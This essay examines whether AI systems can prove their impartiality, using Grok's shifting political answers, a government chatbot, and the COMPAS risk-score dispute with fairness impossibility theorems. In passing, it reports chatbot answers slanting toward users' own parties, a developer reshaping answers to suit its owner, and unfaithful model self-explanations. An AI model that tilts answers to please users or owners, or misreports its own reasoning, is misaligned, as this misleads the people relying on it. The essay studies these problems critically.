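# Can an AI system demonstrate its impartiality to parties who disagree?

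## What impartiality is and what would count as showing it

Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and voters ask them about elections. People who are disadvantaged by an output, or think it is wrong, often accuse the system of bias, and the developer usually denies it. Whether the developer can support that denial with evidence the accusers ought to accept is a question partly for statistics and computer science and partly for law and philosophy, which have studied impartial judges for much longer.

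People on opposing sides can accuse the same AI system of bias. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers written requests. In May 2025, Benzinga reported, Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene called Grok left-leaning after it answered a question about her faith by mentioning her past involvement with the QAnon conspiracy theory. xAI later changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's request, to have Grok assume that some media information is biased. By July, according to Fortune (2025), users were accusing Grok of a conservative tilt, and at least one pointed to an answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

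Tests of Grok's political lean have given both sides evidence to cite. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left by 11 July. The Decoder noted that in a Washington Post test of June 2026, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. The dispute continued in December 2026, when Vice President JD Vance accused the people building AI of pushing their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance was sparing Musk, the only developer who had been caught doing this.

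To answer both camps with the same evidence, xAI would first have to say what it was claiming.

### A claim about influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition for the broad, formal sense of the word. In this sense, an agent A is impartial in respect R, with regard to a group G, exactly when who in G gains or loses has no influence on what A does in that respect.

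The definition leaves G and R open, and a claim of impartiality means little until someone specifies both. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in caring for them, and impartial among the job candidates too, but these are different practices, because merit should decide who gets the job but not which child gets care. She also openly prefers her own children to everyone else's. We therefore can't say whether she is impartial without specifying among whom and in what respect. The same is true of Grok, though we can answer a more specific question, such as whether it describes the voting records of Republican and Democratic senators without regard to which party the description hurts.

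Gert's condition concerns what influences a decision and does not require equal outcomes. Suppose a lending system looks only at income and past repayment, and approves 70% of applicants from one district and 40% from another. If the district that stands to gain plays no part in the decisions, the system is impartial between the districts in Gert's sense. If the bank then adjusts the cut-offs until both districts reach 55%, the outcomes are equal, but who gains now influences who gets a loan. The bank may have excellent reasons for this, but it has given up impartiality in Gert's sense to get equal approval rates, and critics who wanted equal rates and critics who wanted identical treatment will not both be satisfied. An unequal result can be a good reason to look for improper influence, but it is not itself improper influence.

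The definition also covers impartiality that nobody would call a virtue. The encyclopedia's example is a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity, and so is impartial with respect to their religion. John Stuart Mill's fuller definition, in which an impartial agent responds only to the considerations that ought to influence the case, is circular according to the encyclopedia, because it defines the impartial judge as the one who judges properly. A bigger problem for parties in a dispute is that they often disagree about which considerations ought to count.

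### Neutrality, accuracy and fair results

Impartiality is different from neutrality, in the sense of not taking a side on a contested question. Judges have to decide who wins a case, but they can still be impartial. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Conceptions of Judicial Impartiality in Theory and Practice* (2021) traces the distinction to a Canadian Supreme Court case, *R v RDS*. Beverley McLachlin, one of the judges in that case, later wrote that impartiality requires judges to try to open themselves to all perspectives, not to rise above all values. Lawyers who draw this distinction tend to use "neutrality" in a stronger sense, to mean having no preconceptions at all, which they think is humanly impossible. Some legal scholars reply that the distinction is only a matter of how the words are defined.

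The case of a US government chatbot suggests that the distinction between neutrality and impartiality is worth keeping. On 29 September 2026 the government launched the chatbot on the website America.gov. Its answers at first contradicted President Trump, including on the 2020 election, which he wrongly claims to have won. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the White House then made the chatbot stop answering some political questions. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) was more cautious about the cause. It described speculation about interference and noted that the chatbot still contradicted other claims of Trump's. The early answer about the election took a side on a contested question, but nothing about it suggests that anyone chose it to help anyone. If officials stopped the chatbot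 from answering later that week because the answer had embarrassed the president, they made it more neutral, because it no longer took a side, but less impartial, because they chose its silence for his benefit.

An AI system can also be accurate without being impartial. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, observes that there are many ways to deceive using only true facts. A chatbot that listed one party's criminal convictions and the other party's charitable donations could be partial even if every statement were correct. Nor does impartiality ensure accuracy, since using a coin flip to say which of two candidates won an election favors neither candidate but gives the wrong answer half the time.

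A coin toss can also be impartial and still give an unfair result. In another of the Stanford encyclopedia's examples, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons, Bill or Phil, gets a family heirloom. The toss is impartial, but the parent has already promised the heirloom to Phil several times, so Phil has a real grievance if Bill wins. The philosopher Brad Hooker concludes that impartial treatment in Gert's sense is not always morally required and is sometimes morally forbidden. So a developer could prove its system impartial in some stated respect, and a complainant could accept the proof and still be angry for a good reason.

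### Outputs, procedure and hidden preference

A developer who calls a system impartial might be claiming that its outputs show a certain pattern, that it followed a certain procedure, or that it has no hidden preference. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another.

Claims about outputs are the easiest for outsiders to check. The political philosopher Joe Mazor defends a standard of this kind for news organisations that present themselves as non-partisan: a fair-minded, well-informed reader should be unable to discern the journalists' own political views from the coverage. But outputs that look balanced on average can still be slanted for individual users. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a small audit (an examination of a system against a stated criterion by someone other than its operator). In the last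 days before the 2026 midterms, 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then scored each answer for slant without knowing the memory setting. In a preliminary analysis, answers with memory on moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Shifts towards Democrats for Democrats and towards Republicans for Republicans can cancel out, so a test that averaged over all users could miss them.

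Claims about procedure concern how an answer came about. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* recounts a case in which Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to correct it. By the next morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. A sensible person could defend either answer. Critics object that the owner disliked one and got the other, which nobody could have discovered by studying the second answer alone. Hooker's account of applying a rule impartially fits this kind of claim better than Gert's definition does. On Hooker's account, partiality spoils the application of a rule when it conflicts with the distinctions the rule treats as pivotal. A developer can therefore apply a slanted rule impartially, which limits what a clean procedure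 can prove.

Whether an AI system has a hidden preference is much harder to establish. In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and demanded a single name. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT the Democrat 97% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Those percentages cover only the answers that named a major-party candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok named a Republican in 952 of all 1,437 answers, or 66%, and refused in 375.

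Grok's Republican picks may reflect a preference inside the model, but they could also come from a search tool that returns conservative pages or an instruction that the user never sees. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the sources Grok found while searching seemed to strongly influence its picks, and that the researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some requests. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, against 43 for GPT. This follow-up test does not isolate the cause, because it changed both the search setting and the wording of the question. The ordinary chat apps also refused the original question, which Convovo had asked through the developer interface.

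### What a demonstration needs

Evidence demonstrates impartiality only so far as it would probably look different if the system were partial. How far it should move someone also depends on their prior, which is how probable they thought the claim before seeing the evidence. The arithmetic is short:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if impartial ÷ chance of this evidence if partial)

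A critic might think the system has a 10% chance of being impartial, while an onlooker thinks it has a 50% chance. The system then passes a test that impartial systems pass 90% of the time and partial ones 10% of the time. Because impartial systems are nine times as likely to pass, the critic's odds should rise from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%, and the onlooker's from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If partial systems passed almost as often as impartial ones, the result should barely change either person's estimate, however elaborate the test was.

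A demonstration of impartiality also has to convince someone. The Australian Law Reform Commission gives practical reasons why judges must appear impartial as well as be so: people who lose are more likely to accept a decision when they do not doubt the judge's impartiality, and courts depend on public confidence. These reasons do not settle who has to be convinced. Mazor's test relies on the judgment of a fair-minded reader, much as the law on judicial bias relies on that of a fair-minded observer. Stray would ask the people on each side of the controversy. The choice matters because evidence that satisfies a reasonable outsider may satisfy neither Greene nor the users who complained in July.

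The easiest way to get evidence is to ask the system accused of bias, but its answers are weak evidence. FOX 29's *AI bot Grok suggests facts 'clash with some MAGA expectations'* quotes an exchange in which users pressed Grok about its politics. Its answers included a denial that xAI wanted conservative propaganda, an acknowledgement of its earlier statement that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, an explanation that this was part of a push for neutrality, and a remark that its responses often lean left. Either side could quote part of this exchange as an admission of bias.

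The ratio above explains why neither should. The developer under suspicion also trained the model, and a developer who had slanted it would be unlikely to train it to say so, so a denial is about as likely from a slanted model as from an impartial one. A language model also has no guaranteed access to what produced its answers, and its explanations of itself can be unfaithful. Models can misjudge their own even-handedness too. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that they overestimated how well their own attempts to debias news worked on readers across party lines. Confessions should get as little weight as denials. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, reprints a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, that cites as evidence that Grok "itself admitted" one of its advertised features did not work. The feature may well have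 been broken, but Grok's statement adds little evidence that it was.

### The sceptical argument

Systems that score people raise a further difficulty. Many tests of such a system depend on the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the system is predicting, such as the share of borrowers in a district who default. Parties who distrust the system often distrust the records behind that number too. A sceptic can put these troubles together as follows:

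1. A demonstration of impartiality needs a criterion that both parties accept.
2. The plausible criteria conflict, so a system that satisfies one will often fail another.
3. The parties also dispute the facts that go into any criterion, base rates among them.
4. Disclosing the system's method settles neither dispute.
5. Therefore nobody can demonstrate the system's impartiality to these parties.

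Conclusion (5) does not follow from (4) alone, because disclosure is only one kind of evidence. Output tests, cryptographic proofs, outside audits and agreements made before the dispute would also have to fail. Premise (1) is open to question too, since people sometimes accept a procedure without agreeing on what a good result would be. The following sections examine each premise, beginning with the conflict between criteria.

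## Why statistical fairness criteria conflict

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica accused COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied it. Each side cited a true fact about the same records from Broward County, Florida. The dispute became the standard example of premise (2), that plausible fairness criteria conflict.

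### The COMPAS dispute

Most defendants in Broward County filled in a COMPAS questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and kept the 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up. It counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and anyone who scored 5 or more, above "low", as rated higher risk.

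| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.85%. The rate for white defendants was 23.45%. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS more often gave white defendants a low rating, with a false negative rate of 47.72% against 27.99% for Black defendants.

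Northpointe looked instead at the defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Of these, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended, so the rating indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica found that Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates at each score.

Both calculations are sound. Both count the 805 Black defendants who got a higher-risk rating and did not reoffend, but ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe divided it by all Black defendants who got that rating. Northpointe's calculation is useful to a judge who sees a higher-risk rating and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while ProPublica's is useful to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know the chance of getting that rating anyway.

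When ProPublica counted only the scores that COMPAS itself labels "high", 8 to 10, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating, so the disparity did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics objected to. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error distorted the figures that Northpointe relied on, because the share of flagged people who reoffend depends on how many reoffenders the sample contains. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders.

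### Three criteria and an identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) precisely defined the criteria in the dispute and showed why COMPAS could not meet them all.

- **Calibration within groups:** among people with the same risk score, the outcome is equally frequent in each group. Most authors add that the frequency must match the score, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
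- **Predictive parity:** among people flagged as positive, the share who truly are positive is the same in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
- **Error-rate balance:** the false positive rate (FPR) is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate (FNR).

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a bank flags every borrower whose risk of default is above 50%, and the flagged borrowers have risks near 90% in one district and near 60% in another. Flagged borrowers will then default at different rates in the two districts, which violates predictive parity even though every individual score is accurate.

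Chouldechova's result follows from counting. Take a group of N people and write p for its base rate, so that pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The system correctly flags all those with the outcome except the share it misses, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN true positives. For every PPV true positives among the flagged there are (1 − PPV) false positives, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

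FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the base rate expressed as odds. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only this factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B. The system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

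| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four out of five flags are correct, and the system misses one in five people who have the outcome. Yet among people without the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This difference arises, even if nobody treats A more harshly, because a larger share of A has the outcome. The system therefore flags a larger share of A, and its mistaken flags fall on a smaller share of people without the outcome.

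Removing the gap in false positive rates creates a gap in another measure. If A's false positive rate were lowered to 5% and the system still caught 400 people, it could make only 25 false accusations in A, so A's PPV would rise to 94% while B's stayed at 80%. If A's PPV also had to stay at 80%, the system could catch only 100 of the 500 people in A with the outcome.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV and FNR for white defendants had equaled those for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27% by the identity, far below the 45% for Black defendants. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which by itself would lower the white rate to about 20%, but its slightly lower PPV for white defendants raises the rate to the actual 23%.

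Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance could affect sentencing. Suppose every flagged defendant gets the same sentence and every other defendant gets a shorter one. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the time a flag adds multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, then by ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. This is disparate impact, an unequal effect on groups regardless of intent. If a flag led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

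### The impossibility theorem

COMPAS gives scores as well as flags, and the conflict remains even when the scores are not divided into "low" and "high". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered calibration within groups and two conditions that extend error-rate balance to scores. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it.

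Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A perfect predictor meets them by giving 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. If base rates are equal, a system can meet them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score is useless for telling people apart.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 with the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. Summing over all the scores, the total for the group equals the number of its members who have the outcome. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives one equation per group:

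(1 − p)x + py = p

For base rates of 50% and 20%, the equations simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score is perfect. Any two different base rates give the same result. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and many pairs of x and y satisfy them.

This argument applies however the scores were produced. The theorem also holds for a judge who estimates risks by intuition, so replacing the algorithm with a person does not avoid the conflict.

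A system that gives yes-or-no flags can also satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance if it flags only people it is certain about and misses the same share of the people it should flag in each group. Its PPV is then 100% in both groups, and it makes no false positives. Courts and banks can rarely be that certain.

### How much unfairness has to go somewhere

The theorem says that a score must fail some condition, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount. Their result covers any globally calibrated score, which means that 30% of all the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, though perhaps not 30% in each group. For such a score and a yes-or-no outcome:

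weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups in how often people with that score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The weights are largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their actual outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The last term is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

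The proof uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Weighted miscalibration equals the covariance between group and outcome minus the covariance between group and score. Weighted imbalance equals the covariance between group and score minus the part of that covariance that the outcomes account for. Adding the two cancels the covariance between group and score and leaves a quantity that depends on how far the scores fall short of the outcomes.

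The two groups from the worked example show the identity at work. A makes up 500 of the 700 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,300 people without it, so the difference in prevalence is 0.71 − 0.38, or about 0.33. Consider three ways of scoring the same people:

- **Detailed scores:** 0.8 for everyone flagged, 0.2 for the rest of A and 0.05 for the rest of B. Each score is accurate for each group.
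- **One low score:** 0.8 for everyone flagged and about 0.11 for everyone else, whichever group they belong to.
- **Group averages:** 0.5 for everyone in A and 0.2 for everyone in B.

| | Detailed scores | One low score | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.205 |
| Weighted miscalibration | 0 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Weighted imbalance | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Total | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.068 |

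Replacing the detailed scores with one low score more than halves the imbalance, which a developer could advertise as a fairness improvement. But the low score understates the risk of people in A and overstates it for people in B, and the total rises slightly because the scores are less accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that an intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and that one that raises the error also increases total unfairness. They tested this on the COMPAS data with methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, and found that methods which reduced one measure of unfairness tended to increase another, along with the total. Giving a model more features made it more accurate and reduced total unfairness. A party that objects to COMPAS therefore has reason to demand more accurate predictions as well as a different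 balance of errors.

However, the budget is a net figure. If a system scores people in A too high in one part of the population and too low in another, the errors can cancel out, so the total can be small even though both sets of people have a grievance. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and say a regulator who cares about the largest single gap should measure that instead.

### How far the conflict reaches

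These results all concern exact equality or the sum of the gaps, but parties to a real dispute might accept small gaps. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners usually do, and that the conflict then often disappears. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups while differing between the groups by no more than a chosen tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten percentage points increased the count on their grid from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, they still found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

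COMPAS's base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, fall in that range. With these rates, the identity allows PPVs of 65% and 60%, false negative rates of 50% and 45%, and false positive rates of about 28% and 23%, so the groups differ by no more than five points on any of the three measures. But half of the Black defendants who reoffended would then have a low rating, up from 28% in ProPublica's data. The identity also does not show that any set of questions can produce such a score.

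The conflict is harder to resolve in the worked example. Letting A's PPV rise to 85% and its false negative rate to 25% lowers its false positive rate to 13%, still eight points above B's.

Bell and colleagues also looked for near-equal solutions in five real datasets. For each task they fixed the share of people to select and allowed 30% of the selections to be mistakes. When they predicted loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they found an acceptable selection of every size. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, or for the Ukrainian-language exam, where they were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. The identity depends on odds, so a small gap in base rates can matter as much when outcomes are rare as a large gap does when they are common. In the Ukrainian-language exam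 the gap was only about six points, but the boys' odds were more than two and a half times the girls'.

The experiment used the true outcomes to search for selections, so it shows that an acceptable selection of people exists, but not that a system could find it when it has to predict the outcomes. The parties would also have to agree on how large a gap to tolerate. A five-point gap in false positive rates means that one group has 50 more people wrongly flagged for every 1,000 without the outcome, and that group may not consider the gap small.

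Withholding group membership from the system might not avoid the dispute, although it seems a simple way to be impartial in Gert's sense. Benger and Ligett (2025) prove in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that full calibration within groups may be impossible when the data do not fully reveal the group. COMPAS has a problem of this kind with sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. That test would have let a defendant's sex influence the score so that the same score would indicate the same risk for both sexes.

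Some conflicts depend on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose a bank predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and every share from nothing to the whole is equally common. The bank can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the others. Most of the better payers belong to one district and most of the worse payers to another, but among borrowers with the same prediction, the share repaid is unrelated to district. Elzayn and Goldin use an example with this structure to show that a score can be calibrated within groups and balanced across them even when the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. The example works only because the data fit a special pattern, and they also give conditions under which a score again cannot meet both criteria.

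### Criteria that can hold together

Parties could also look for criteria that do not conflict. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common criteria for yes-or-no predictions and found 12 compatible sets, seven pairs and five triples, to which none of the other criteria could be added. They counted a set as compatible only if a non-trivial range of results could satisfy it for a non-trivial range of base rates, so compatibility does not depend on the groups happening to be equal.

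An earlier version, *Maximal Fairness* (2023), lists the five triples. The worked example satisfies one of them: equal PPV, equal FNR and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. So the system that flags innocent members of A four times as often meets as many of the seven criteria as any system can when base rates differ.

Another triple consists of equal FPR, equal FNR and equal overall accuracy. A system can satisfy all three if both error rates are 20% in groups A and B. Its accuracy is then 80% in each group, and ProPublica's objection would not apply. But it now flags 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly in B, so it fails Northpointe's criterion because half of its flags in B are mistakes, compared with one in five in A.

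A third triple, equal FPR, equal FNR and demographic parity, can be satisfied when base rates differ, but only by a system whose predictions are useless. Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group. That share is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If FPR and FNR are equal across groups with different base rates, the share can be equal only if people with and without the outcome are equally likely to be flagged. Such a system predicts the outcome no better than flagging people at random. Defrance and De Bie state that their definition of "possible" does not require a useful prediction.

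### Whether every criterion matters

If fairness required only one of the conflicting criteria, a developer could meet that one and tell critics who cite the others that they are mistaken. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for something close to this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm predicts whether each person's coin will land heads, using the coin's bias as the score and ignoring which room the person is in. No prediction could be better, and it is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone.

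Groups A and B can be treated as the rooms. Room A holds 500 coins that land heads 80% of the time and 500 that land heads 20% of the time. Room B holds 200 coins that land heads 80% of the time and 800 that land heads 5% of the time. An algorithm that flags every coin more likely to land heads than tails will on average produce the table above, with false positive rates of 20% in A and 5% in B. The rates differ only because the rooms hold different coins. In Hedden's example, the rooms have equal base rates, and the fair algorithm still violates every criterion on his list except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness.

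Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues replied to Hedden in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). They accept that his algorithm is fair, but point out that it uses facts about each coin, whereas risk scores for people usually come from data about other, similar people. They think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for defendants.

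The disagreement depends on what a risk score describes. A defendant with a 60% score belongs to a class of people of whom 60% reoffended. The score doesn't measure the defendant's own tendency to reoffend, and a different questionnaire might have put the same person in a class with a rate of 20%. If the questions are worse at telling people apart in one group, its members suffer for the system's lack of information. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro made a similar complaint about predictive parity in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, saying that one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

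The reply weakens Hedden's argument by giving a reason to care about error rates when scores come from other people's data. It does not show that the rates must be equal, and the coins remain a clear case in which unequal error rates wrong nobody. A critic who relies on a gap in error rates therefore has to explain why that particular gap is unfair, for instance because the questionnaire distinguishes less well among Black defendants than among white ones.

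Even if Hedden is right, calibration within groups would not show that a system is impartial, because an extremely partial system can be calibrated. The system in the earlier table scores each person by their group's average and ignores everything else about them. It is still perfectly calibrated, because half of the people in A with a score of 0.5 have the outcome, as do a fifth of the people in B with a score of 0.2. Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary, not that it is sufficient.

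### What each side can still say

Northpointe could truthfully say that Black and white defendants in Broward County with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate, and ProPublica could truthfully reply that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk. Later in 2016, ProPublica reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct then rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants but stayed at 59% for white defendants. Northpointe could then have certified equal error rates, but a white defendant rated higher-risk could have objected that the rating was less reliable for white people.

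A certificate has to specify the criterion, the groups, the cut-off, the tolerance and the data to be true and checkable. The claim "COMPAS is racially neutral" specifies none of these. A cryptographic proof that the model meets the specified criterion could make a certificate more trustworthy, but it could not make the model meet the other criterion as well.

Neither side's statement settles whether COMPAS is impartial in Gert's sense, which depends on whether race influences the score. The coin example shows that error rates can differ even when group has no influence on the score, and the group-average example shows that a score can be calibrated even when group is the only influence. When base rates differ, an impartial and reasonably accurate system will usually have unequal false positive rates, so finding them is at most weak evidence that the system is partial. ProPublica also ran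 a test that comes closer to measuring influence. After controlling for prior crimes, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the test left out, and these could explain the gap.

Every figure in the dispute is also based on the assumptions that people who were arrested had reoffended and that people who were not arrested had not. A party that distrusts the police has no reason to accept either assumption.

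## When the parties dispute the base rates

In the COMPAS dispute, each group's base rate is the share of its members who were arrested again. A base rate is always a measurement like this, and its error can be larger for one group than for another. When it is, every figure that depends on the outcome is also wrong, including calibration, positive predictive value and error rates.

### What the records leave out

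Police never catch some reoffenders, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. If both errors were equally common in two groups, comparing the groups' recorded rates might still be roughly right. But *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers the case where police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. That group's recorded reoffending rate can then be too high compared with the other's, and a model that learns from the records will probably discriminate. The true rates typically can't be measured, so in practice nobody knows whether the groups really differ.

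Some outcomes are never recorded. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases them, an employer sees only how the people it hired perform, and a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of whom would default. In the first district the bank lends to everyone and records 200 defaults, a rate of 20%. In the second it lends only to the 500 applicants with the best references, and 50 of them default, a rate of 10%. The districts are equally risky, but the first looks twice as risky in the bank's records. The bank may have been stricter in the second district because its managers disliked the people there, in which case their prejudice made those people look safer.

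A bank can fill this gap by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a court would find it harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random to collect better data.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a decision-maker would like to use from the features that stand in for them in the records. A college might want students with grit, but it can't observe grit, so it uses a questionnaire score. An employer who wants people who know the job looks at years of experience. To get from the records to a claim about fairness, someone has to assume something about the traits that nobody can see. Friedler and colleagues name two common assumptions:

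- **What you see is what you get:** the records closely match the true traits. Formally, for any two people, the difference between them in the records is within a small error ε of the true difference.
- **We're all equal:** the groups have nearly the same distribution of true traits, so any large difference between their records is an artefact.

The second assumption also has a moral version, in which the decision should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same for both versions, but proof that the groups differ would refute only the factual one.

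Each assumption makes a different system fair. Suppose applicants from one group average 600 on an admissions test, applicants from another average 550, and the college admits everyone above 600. If the scores reflect ability, this is fair, and lowering the second group's cut-off to 550 would admit someone with 560 ahead of an abler applicant from the first group with 590. If the groups are equally able and everyone in the second group scores 50 points too low, the single cut-off is unfair, because an applicant from that group with 560 is as able as one from the first group with 610 but is rejected. This is a real worry about admissions tests. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American test-takers.

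Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the records are accurate, a system that treats people with similar records similarly will also treat people with similar true traits similarly, because the total error is at most the sum of the error in the records and the error in the system. If the groups are alike, a system that gives both groups similar decisions overall does not favor either group. But if either system is used under the other's assumption, it can cause the harm the other was meant to prevent.

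Both assumptions can be false at once. Suppose 20 of the 50 points reflect a real difference in ability and the other 30 come from biased measurement. A single cut-off then puts the second group at a 30-point disadvantage, while lowering that group's cut-off by 50 points puts the first group at a 20-point disadvantage. Friedler and colleagues use a case like this to show that neither kind of system is reliably fair unless its assumption holds.

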